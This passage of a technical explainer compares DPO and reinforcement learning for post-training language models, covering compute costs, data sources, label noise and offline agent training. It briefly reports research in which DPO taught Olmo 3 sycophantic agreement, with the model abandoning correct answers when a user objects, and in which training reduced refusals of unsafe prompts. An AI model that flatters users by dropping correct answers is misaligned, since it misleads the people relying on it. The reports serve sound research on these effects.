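| GRPO group of eight, with an automatic check and no reference model | 64NT |
| GRPO group of eight, with a reward model and a reference model | 96NT |

If both methods start by generating and scoring eight responses, DPO takes half as much compute as GRPO, mainly because it trains on only two of them. Offline DPO saves more when a developer reuses the pairs, since each further run takes only 12NT to 16NT of compute per pair.

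The pairs can also take little compute to make. For Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model generated the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model generated the rejected ones, so nobody had to score them. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, generating each pair this way adds only about 2NT operations. Human labels would add wages and weeks of waiting, which a count of operations doesn't include.

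### GPU-hours and gains in Olmo 3

In practice the gap can be far wider than sixfold. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours for each stage of Olmo 3's final training runs. The table lists these alongside the average gain in benchmark score, calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' published results. The average gives equal weight to 17 benchmarks for Think and 20 for Instruct.

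| | DPO, GPU-hours | RL training, GPU-hours | RL generation, GPU-hours | Gain from DPO | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | +6.9 | +3.3 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | +9.3 | +4.8 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | +2.0 | +4.6 |

Reinforcement learning used about 7 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for 32B Instruct and 145 times as many for 32B Think. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use, DPO for 32B Think cost about $1,300 and reinforcement learning about $192,000. The energy ratio for 32B Think was even higher, at almost 200, because the GPUs that generate responses draw about 600 watts each, while those running DPO draw 272 to 361.

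Reinforcement learning for 32B Think may have taken more than 95,900 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues describe about 5 days of it before the first release and another 21 days on 224 GPUs afterwards. If all 26 days ran on 224 GPUs, the total would be about 140,000 GPU-hours.

DPO raised the average scores of the Instruct models more than reinforcement learning did, and those of the Think models less. Per GPU-hour, it produced larger gains on all four models. But DPO came first, when there was more room to improve, and its preference pairs carried some of the ability of a stronger model. The averages also combine very different results for different skills, as the 32B Think results show.

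| 32B Think | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and made instruction-following slightly worse. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score on IFBench, where a program can check the responses, but erased all of DPO's gains on chat. Ai2 stopped the reinforcement learning run at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, while scores were still rising.

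### Why generation takes so long

The number of operations explains only a small part of the 145-fold gap. Ai2's DPO dataset for Think has 200,000 pairs. If their responses averaged 10,000 tokens, about the length of those in the reinforcement learning stage, DPO would need roughly 32 billion × N operations. Generating and training on the approximately 18.7 billion tokens used in reinforcement learning takes about 150 billion × N operations, less than five times as many. Most of the remaining factor of 30 must come from how well each stage uses its GPUs.

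DPO starts with complete responses, so a GPU can process all the tokens of a response in parallel. On-policy reinforcement learning has to generate responses one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the hardware has to read all of them from memory for every new token. Responses generated together can share each read, but each needs its own memory for attention, which limits how many fit. In a benchmark of Ai2's system, the generating GPUs used 43% of their memory bandwidth but only 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Pretraining the 32B model used about 41% of arithmetic capacity.

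At the pretraining speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, training on 18.7 billion tokens would take about 2,650 GPU-hours, but the training side of the reinforcement learning run took 27,400. Generating the same tokens needs a third as many operations, so it would take about 880 GPU-hours at the same efficiency, but it took 68,500. A small part of that excess came from responses that the system discarded because every response in their group had received the same reward.

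The training GPUs were inefficient mainly because they had to wait for batches to be generated. For 32B Think, Ai2 used 160 GPUs for generation and 64 for training, but the training GPUs were still idle about three-quarters of the time. In one typical run, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds and training on it took 125 seconds.

Ai2's software improvements raised generation from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second on the same hardware. Ai2 started a new response whenever one finished, rather than waiting for the longest response in each batch. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens but could run to about 32,000, so waiting would have wasted up to 54% of generating capacity. Ai2 also loaded new weights into the generating model without stopping responses that were under way, which relies on the tolerance for slightly outdated responses that Meta's experiments measured. Better handling of parallel tasks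 also increased the speed.

When responses are short, training can need more GPUs than generation instead of fewer. Ai2 used 240 GPUs for training and 16 for generation with the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). The task was competition maths without long chains of reasoning, and the model's size also made training need a lot of memory.

### Memory for the extra networks

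In a common set-up, each parameter of a network in training takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for values the optimiser stores at higher precision. A frozen network needs only 2 bytes per parameter. Training a 32-billion-parameter policy therefore takes 512 gigabytes, more than six 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, not counting intermediate results.

DPO adds 64 gigabytes for the reference model to the 512 needed to train the policy, or nothing if the trainer has already stored that model's probabilities. PPO adds a value network, a reward model and a reference model. If all three are the same size as the policy, the total is 1,152 gigabytes. GRPO with an automatic check and no reference model needs only the original 512, but each group of GPUs that generates responses needs its own copy of the policy. For 32B Think, Ai2 ran 20 copies, one on each eight-GPU server.

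Training Tülu 3's largest policy would take about 6.5 terabytes of memory in this set-up, and a value network of the same size would double that. Ai2 instead used an 8-billion-parameter value network, which takes about 0.13 terabytes, but still had to end the reinforcement learning early for lack of compute.

DPO needs less compute. It took about 10 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter version. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated the DPO and GRPO stages of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters to study how to detect training data, and it also used 8 GPUs for DPO. A university group can often get access to a single 8-GPU server.

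### From a new rule to a retrained model

Suppose a developer wants a model's answers to follow a new formatting rule. For DPO, the developer has to make pairs in which the chosen response follows the rule and the rejected one breaks it, and remove old pairs that teach the opposite. For reinforcement learning, a programmer can write a check for the rule in an afternoon and add it to the reward. If the rule calls for judgement, such as "be tactful", reinforcement learning also needs new comparisons, and the developer has to train a new reward model on them before training the policy.

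After that, DPO is much faster than reinforcement learning. Trying a full range of learning rates on the 32B Think model took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, although an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. Reinforcement learning on 7B Think first took about 15 days, and repeating it with the improved software took 6 days.

This difference in cost affects how many experiments a team can run. For DPO, Ai2 varied the learning rate and dataset size, and compared nine hand-made prompt mixtures for the Instruct model. It couldn't afford to do the same for reinforcement learning, so it tested datasets separately for 500 to 1,000 steps, tried algorithm changes on maths alone, and reused the 7B model's mixture for the 32B model without retuning it.

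Reinforcement learning also took more compute to develop. Its experiments and failed runs used 20 times as many GPU-hours as DPO's, even though Morrison and colleagues count only about 11 such hours for every hour in the final runs, compared with about 34 for DPO. In *Olmo 3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert gives DPO's lower development requirements as the reason for keeping it "despite its critics", calling it "highly iterable, cheap, and stable".

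How much a developer can reuse depends on what has changed:

- **Preference pairs** work with any new model, though they may suit it less well. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a successor to Olmo 3 with a different architecture, used the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs unchanged.
- **Stored reference probabilities** are valid only for one reference model and one set of pairs. A new round of supervised fine-tuning means computing them again, at 4NT per pair.
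- **Automatic checks** carry over to any model. A reward model does too, as long as the new policy's responses resemble its training data.
- **Prompts for reinforcement learning** depend partly on the starting model. For 7B Think, Ai2 dropped those that the model solved in more than 62.5% of eight attempts, since easy prompts teach it little.

Changing the data can also make either method's results worse. With DPO, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped rising at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while maths scores kept improving for longer. Adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding. Each new dataset therefore needs a new search for the best size. With reinforcement learning, training on instruction-following alone raised the score on that skill but lowered the score on chat. Ai2 avoided this by training on a mix of domains, but a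 change to one reward can then require a new run on all of them.

Groups with less time or money sometimes skip reinforcement learning. *Olmo Hybrid* stops after DPO in what it calls a preliminary version. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how pretraining text about AI affects a model's behaviour, follows the Olmo 3 recipe through DPO and leaves reinforcement learning for future work. Ai2 has not yet published a full recipe for a generation after Olmo 3. Its news from August to November 2026 includes new training software, Olmo-core 3, but no Olmo 4.

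### What DPO adds before reinforcement learning

A developer might skip DPO if reinforcement learning brings the larger gains in reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues tested skipping DPO on 7B Think with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Their average score covers ten benchmarks.

| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
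| Fine-tuning + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning + RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning + DPO + RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone, at a small fraction of the cost, and the combination did best. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the methods mostly improve different things. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less on one benchmark mean little.

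Zhao and colleagues give a general reason for combining the stages. Responses from other sources can show a model behaviour that it would rarely produce itself, while training on its own responses corrects the mistakes it actually makes. The Olmo results fit this. DPO raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem was correct, so the model could solve new problems, which reinforcement learning had not achieved in *DeepSeekMath*. However, a stronger model wrote the chosen responses for DPO, so the improvement may come from those responses as much as from the loss.

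The DPO model with the highest scores may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the highest-scoring model is the best starting point after supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on logic puzzles with many versions of the fine-tuning loss, then gave each model identical reinforcement learning. The ranking changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that scored best before reinforcement learning scored worst after it.

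They blame the mismatch between the model that wrote the fine-tuning data and the policy. Fine-tuning may teach the policy to begin responses that the data-writing model could finish but the policy can't. Their remedy, PEAR, weights each token by how likely the policy is, relative to that model, to produce the rest of the response after it. If the data-writing model would do so 72% of the time and the policy 7.2% of the time, the token gets about a tenth of its usual weight. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 38.3% accuracy on the puzzles with PEAR, compared with 13.1% without it.

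Ai2 saw a similar reversal with DPO, which the experiments did not include. To keep Olmo 3 Instruct from learning the usual bias towards long answers, Ai2 removed chat pairs in which the two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting DPO model wrote shorter answers and scored lower than the model trained without the filter, especially on maths. After reinforcement learning, it scored higher than the unfiltered model, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response. Ai2 now runs reinforcement learning on two DPO models, the one with the best scores and one that its staff preferred in informal tests.

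### What other developers disclose

Ai2 still uses DPO, which has become unusual among developers that describe their methods. Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, compare published recipes in a 2026 Interconnects podcast episode, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. The table draws on their summary.

| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, July 2024) | Six rounds of selecting the best responses, fine-tuning and DPO, with no online reinforcement learning |
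| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuning on selected responses, more reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Fine-tuning, then joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general use in turn |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | More than ten specialist models, combined by on-policy distillation |
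| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, June 2026) | Three specialist runs of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on their outputs, a final run |

Timbers observes that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1. Developers still use preferences, but mostly as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The summary is brief, so a recipe listed without DPO may still use it in a smaller role, such as training a specialist model.

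The newest recipes also rely less on a single large run of reinforcement learning. When one run mixes maths, programming and agent tasks, gains in one area eventually worsen performance in another. The recipes for Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead train a specialist for each area, then train a general model, the student, to learn from all of them. The student generates its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token towards the relevant specialist's. The responses are therefore still on-policy, but a much more detailed signal replaces the reward.

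Lambert attributes Ai2's simpler recipe partly to its staff size, since a large company can give each specialist to a separate team. He also doubts that a recipe led by reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek's, would be useful for models as small as Olmo 3. So the decline of DPO at the largest developers does not show that a smaller team should drop it.

The summary says only that closed developers were using many stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2024, and gives no recipe for the current models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Figures on resource use are even harder to find, and Morrison and colleagues know of no earlier work that breaks down the environmental impact of post-training by stage. The 145-fold gap for 32B Think comes from one institute, one model and one set of software, and no other large developer has published figures to compare it with.

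## Why on-policy data helped Llama-3 and hurt Zephyr

In Meta's experiments, DPO worked better on responses the model had recently written itself, yet Ai2 runs DPO on responses from other models. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the better source depends on the model. On-policy pairs improved Llama-3 about three times as much as static pairs did, but Zephyr only 0.4 times as much.

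The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answer each prompt. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained answered each of the same roughly 61,000 prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training at Meta, whereas Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, had received only supervised fine-tuning.

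Sun and colleagues trained each model for two rounds, with every combination of the two sources. Each round took about 480 updates, so the "on-policy" responses were several hundred updates old by the end of the round. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
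| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

On-policy pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.6 points, so they hurt it only in comparison with static pairs. Only Phi-2 got worse. The better choice of data for Zephyr also changed during training. After one round on static pairs, on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more static pairs.

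### Two proposed stages

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing training into two stages. Early on, a model rarely writes anything the judge rates highly, so it needs varied pairs to learn what the judge prefers. Later it can write good responses itself, and it learns more from comparing those.

To separate the effect of these properties from the effect of who wrote the responses, they had Llama-3 write both responses in each pair and trained Zephyr on the result. These responses were better than the static ones but more alike within each pair. Training on them raised untrained Zephyr to 13.5, almost the same as training on its own responses. After a first round of training on static pairs, Llama-3's responses raised Zephyr to 29.3, compared with 33.3 for its own responses and 23.8 for more static pairs. Who wrote the responses therefore made little difference when Zephyr was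 untrained, but its own responses had some advantage after the static round.

The measure of variety is weak, however. It is the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the two responses in a pair, which is a poor guide to how varied the responses are across the whole dataset. The static pairs also usually came from two different models, so their responses probably differed more in quality, which could explain the early advantage just as well as variety.

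### What the boundary score predicts

To find out which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues take 2,000 prompts, each with two responses from the model and two from the static dataset. PairRM compares each of the model's responses with each static one. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the rule is to use on-policy pairs for training. The check adds about 3% to the compute needed for one pass through the training data.

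The justification starts from an imagined ideal source of text, in which one response is more probable than another exactly when the judge prefers it. A developer should train on whichever source ranks responses more like the ideal. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, so the source that agrees more with the ideal is the one whose responses the judge prefers more often.

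The published formula for the boundary score puts the static dataset's wins in the numerator, but this contradicts the algorithm, and the scores make sense only as the model's share of wins. Before training, Llama-3 scored 0.62, Zephyr 0.40 and Phi-2 0.23. Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, scored 0.35 and 0.22, and both did better on static pairs, as predicted.

The score correctly predicted whether on-policy or static pairs would work better in 22 of 24 comparisons, including tests of the first three models with the SLiC loss. One miss was Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the score of 0.58 favoured on-policy pairs but static pairs improved it more. A GPT-4 judge rated the static responses higher there, so PairRM's ratings may have been wrong. The other miss was Llama-3 with SLiC, which fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when on-policy pairs followed static ones.

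Developers can calculate the score before training, so they can use it to predict the result. The idea of two stages adds less. A developer who measured the score only once, at the start, would have chosen correctly in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The evidence that models pass from one stage to the other comes almost entirely from Zephyr. Sun and colleagues also note that the same model can be in different stages at the same time for different static datasets or judges. A model's stage therefore mostly describes whether it writes better responses than the dataset contains, according to a particular judge.

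A developer also can't use the score to predict whether either source will help. In Pythia's first round, both made the model worse. All the models used the same learning rate and β with DPO, and the weaker ones might have done better with other settings.

A static dataset can be bad in several ways, and DPO and reinforcement learning respond differently to each.

### Wrong labels

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual share of flipped labels at 5% to 20%. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, as they would if each flipped about 16% of labels at random.

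Datasets rarely contain many labels for the same pair, so a method can only average out labelling mistakes across similar pairs. A reward model that learns general features will do this, but a network that memorises each pair will also learn the mistakes. In the DP3O experiments, a DPO policy memorised random labels faster than a preference model did.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, their loss is

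[ (1 − ε) · L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε · L(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(y⁺, y⁻) is the DPO loss with the recorded label and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the same loss with the label reversed. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the policy's implicit reward is 1 higher for the truly better response than for the other.

| | Correct label (80% of pairs) | Flipped label (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| Corrected loss | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

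The corrected average loss, 0.31, equals DPO's loss with clean labels. Flipped labels cut the gradient's average push towards the better response from 0.27β to 0.07β, and the correction restores it to 0.27β.

The correction works only on average. On a pair with a flipped label, the corrected loss pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. It also keeps pushing however large the gap becomes, because the weight on each pair stays above ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third in this example. The theory implies the method needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%.

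Label smoothing is a simpler remedy that adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This gives each pair a finite target gap, about 1.4 when ε is 0.2.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both remedies by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier whose top score is 1.

| | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Noisy, with smoothing | Noisy, with correction |
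|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The noise reduced PPO's performance more than DPO's, so training a separate reward model did not remove the noise's effect. The same correction helped when Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to the reward model's loss. However, the film-review task is easy, and the noise was artificial, with labels flipped at a known rate.

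Real labelling mistakes are more common on pairs that are hard to judge, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on the pair. DPO was among the methods that were harmed most, while label smoothing and the correction gave moderate protection. A method that learned each pair's chance of being flipped did better.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also adjusts the weight of individual pairs. It measured win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means equally good. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the reweighted version's rose from 53.4% to 55.1%. Since the reweighted version beat clean-label DPO, it must do more than undo the flips. It may, for example, correct mistakes in the original labels or limit overfitting.

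### Weak responses

Supervised fine-tuning on bad responses teaches a model to write bad responses. DPO can still use them to improve a model, because it trains on the difference between two responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a deliberately trivial goal, getting Llama-3.2-3B to write more bold headings.

| Training | Bold headings per response |
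|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

DPO pushed the model in the preferred direction far beyond either example, until nearly every word was a heading. The same extrapolation can improve a model on real tasks. Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on pairs of responses from two smaller models. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, and that data relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o.

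Nobody checked which response in each pair was better. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, about 20% of its labels differed from those given by the size rule, but training on the new labels gave a similar score of 62.9. Some label noise is evidently harmless when the average quality gap is wide enough. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

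The chosen responses still can't be arbitrarily bad. Responses from the 1.5B model, which scored 11.4 points below the model in training, raised the average by only 2.1 points. To explain why weak pairs work, Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier learning from two flawed teachers. Moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one usually moves the student towards the truth, because in a model with many dimensions the teachers' errors rarely align with the student's.

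Reinforcement learning also uses relative quality. GRPO can improve a model using a group of poor responses, as long as some score higher than others. If an automatic check fails all of them, the group gives no training signal, whereas a preference pair can still show which of two failed responses was closer to passing.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve the previous generation's preference data by using better models to write the responses, but saw no gain. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in quality did help. They also adopted the size rule, using a much stronger model to write the chosen responses than Geng and colleagues did. Combining these pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1 worked better than using either set alone, because each improved different skills.

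### Responses written by another model

The size rule has a weakness, which is that quality isn't the only difference between two models. Suppose one model C writes every chosen response and another model R every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then

r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model gives to the response. DPO aims to multiply the reference model's probabilities by this ratio raised to the power 1/β. Anything C does more often than R becomes a target, whether or not it makes the response better.

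Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how accurately a classifier can pick the chosen response from a single habit. If C shows the habit in a share p of its responses and R in a share q, the accuracy is ½ + ½|p − q|. For example, if C uses bullet points 80% of the time and R 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. A larger pool of models can, because the same habit then appears in both chosen and rejected responses.

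Their results are much less encouraging than those of Geng and colleagues. They trained six models on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Half of the models got worse, and the rest stayed about the same or gained much less than they did from pairs written by many models. For a seventh, OLMo2-1B, the original multi-model data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while pairs from two models lowered it by 0.1 on average. The original data differed both in its variety and in having its winners chosen by an LLM judge. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the models tested. It remains unclear why the size rule worked so well for Tülu 3 and so badly here.

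A habit can also pass from one model to another without appearing openly in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO and stayed there through reinforcement learning.

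About half of the DPO pairs came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on those pairs alone gave way 35% of the time, and reversing the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the log of the ratio between the two source models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

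Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give way in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the increase came from the contrast between the two writers.

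On-policy reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own responses, not directly on another model's text. But a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs is trained with the same loss as DPO, so it should learn the same ratio and reward the same habits. Using an automatic check instead of a reward model avoids this, though in Olmo 3 it did not undo what the model had already learned from DPO.

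### Pairs that are too alike

Sampling both responses in a pair from a single model brings the opposite risk, that they barely differ. DPO can then cause likelihood displacement, lowering the probability of the chosen response along with the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, this made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse fewer unsafe prompts after training on on-policy pairs. When both of a model's answers were refusals, PairRM picked the better one. Human-labelled static pairs from a varied set of models did not cause the problem.

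The pairs responsible for displacement can be found with a similarity score, c·r − c·c, where c and r are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Identical responses score 0, and clearly different ones usually score below that. Training lowered the probability of the chosen responses further when the pairs were more similar by this score. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

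Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the refusal rate from falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the chosen response's probability, prevented the fall without discarding data, but improved refusals less than filtering did.

Later work often avoids such pairs from the start. Janiak and colleagues filtered their safety data, and Meta paired the best response with the worst. Displacement may also explain two failures in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, where Tülu 3 got worse after training to prefer Qwen 2.5 72B's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model. Both responses in each pair were better than Tülu 3's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

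GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards, but a learned reward model rarely scores responses exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small differences, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the difference of 0.01 is noise, GRPO gives it as much weight as a real difference of 1.

### How much the data matter, and where the problem goes

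In 2024, Ivison and colleagues tried to rank the components of preference training by changing the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn, starting from a 13-billion-parameter model.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.8 |
| DPO, worst of 14 datasets | 51.5 |
| DPO, best dataset (UltraFeedback) | 61.0 |
| PPO, same dataset, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 |
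| PPO, 70B reward model, more maths and coding prompts | 62.4 |

Data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking partly reflects the number of options compared, since 14 datasets leave more room for variation than two algorithms. Dataset size was a poor guide to quality, as a set of 9,270 human comparisons scored 58.0, almost the same as one of 158,530. Careful labels, with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, mattered more than which models wrote the responses.

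Later results change how to read this ranking. Online DPO matched GRPO in Meta's experiments, so some of PPO's 1.2-point lead over offline DPO may have come from using responses generated during training. The delta learning results support the finding that strong responses are not essential, but later work on the patterns typical of each generator shows that the source of the responses still matters. Automatic checks have also made prompts and rewards more important than they looked in 2024, as Olmo 3's gains in following precise instructions show.

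Without automatic checks, on-policy training moves much of the data problem into the reward model. The clearest example is training on Chatbot Arena votes. DPO on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, apparently because the voters often preferred toxic answers. PPO with a reward model trained on the same votes also lowered the score, but only to 79.4.

A reward model must also score responses accurately when the prompts are unlike those in its training data. The 70B reward model worked well on school maths problems, and PPO on those prompts raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO gave worse results on maths prompts than on UltraFeedback's own prompts, even though maths was the skill being tested.

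Checking a reward model's accuracy beforehand may not reveal such problems. Adding more datasets to the 13B reward model's training raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with the more accurate reward model scored 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 of the policy trained with the less accurate one.

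## Training research agents with and without online exploration

In most of the experiments so far, a model writes one response, which is then evaluated. A research agent takes many steps before it answers. It searches the web, opens pages and searches again, and each result changes what it sees next. Online training has to repeat these steps for every new response, which is slow and costs money.

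In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a good research agent needs online training. The group, from Fudan University, Tencent and the University of Hong Kong, trained an agent with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and compared it with agents trained with online reinforcement learning.

### How OffSeeker builds its preference pairs

OffSeeker is a version of Qwen3-8B with four tools: web search, a page reader, Wikipedia search and a Python interpreter. Its training questions come from a pipeline in which a language model explores the web starting from obscure topics, writes questions that need several linked searches, and removes clues that would make the answers easy to look up. The pipeline produced about 66,000 questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made an average of 11.2 tool calls to answer each one.

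Zhou and colleagues first had proprietary models answer such questions on the live web, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 33,000 runs that passed their quality filters. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and another language model scored every run for logical consistency, factual accuracy and overall quality. For each task, the researchers paired each of the two best runs with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs. They kept only the pairs in which the preferred run scored strictly higher, which left about 21,000.

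The agent therefore explored the web only before DPO began. As in the original DPO recipe, it generated both runs in every pair and generated no new runs once the policy started to change.

Two details of the training are unclear. DPO had a limit of 48,000 tokens per run, compared with 128,000 for fine-tuning, so the longest runs must have been shortened or left out. Zhou and colleagues also describe one pass through the pairs, which takes only about 41 updates in batches of 512, but they use the model after 200 updates.

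### Scores and costs against agents trained online

The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained online. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require tools, and BrowseComp consists of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The costs are Zhou and colleagues' estimates of search fees during online training.

| | Parameters | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English | Search fees |
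|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, fine-tuned | 8B | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | None |
| OffSeeker, after DPO | 8B | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | None |
| WebExplorer | 8B | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | Over $2,918 |
| DeepDive | 9B | – | 15.1 | 6.3 | Over $4,300 |
| WebSailor | 32B | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | No estimate |
| WebSailor | 72B | 55.4 | 30.1 | 12.0 | No estimate |
| WebSailor-V2 | 30B | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | No estimate |
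| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30B | 70.9 | 46.7 | 43.4 | No estimate |

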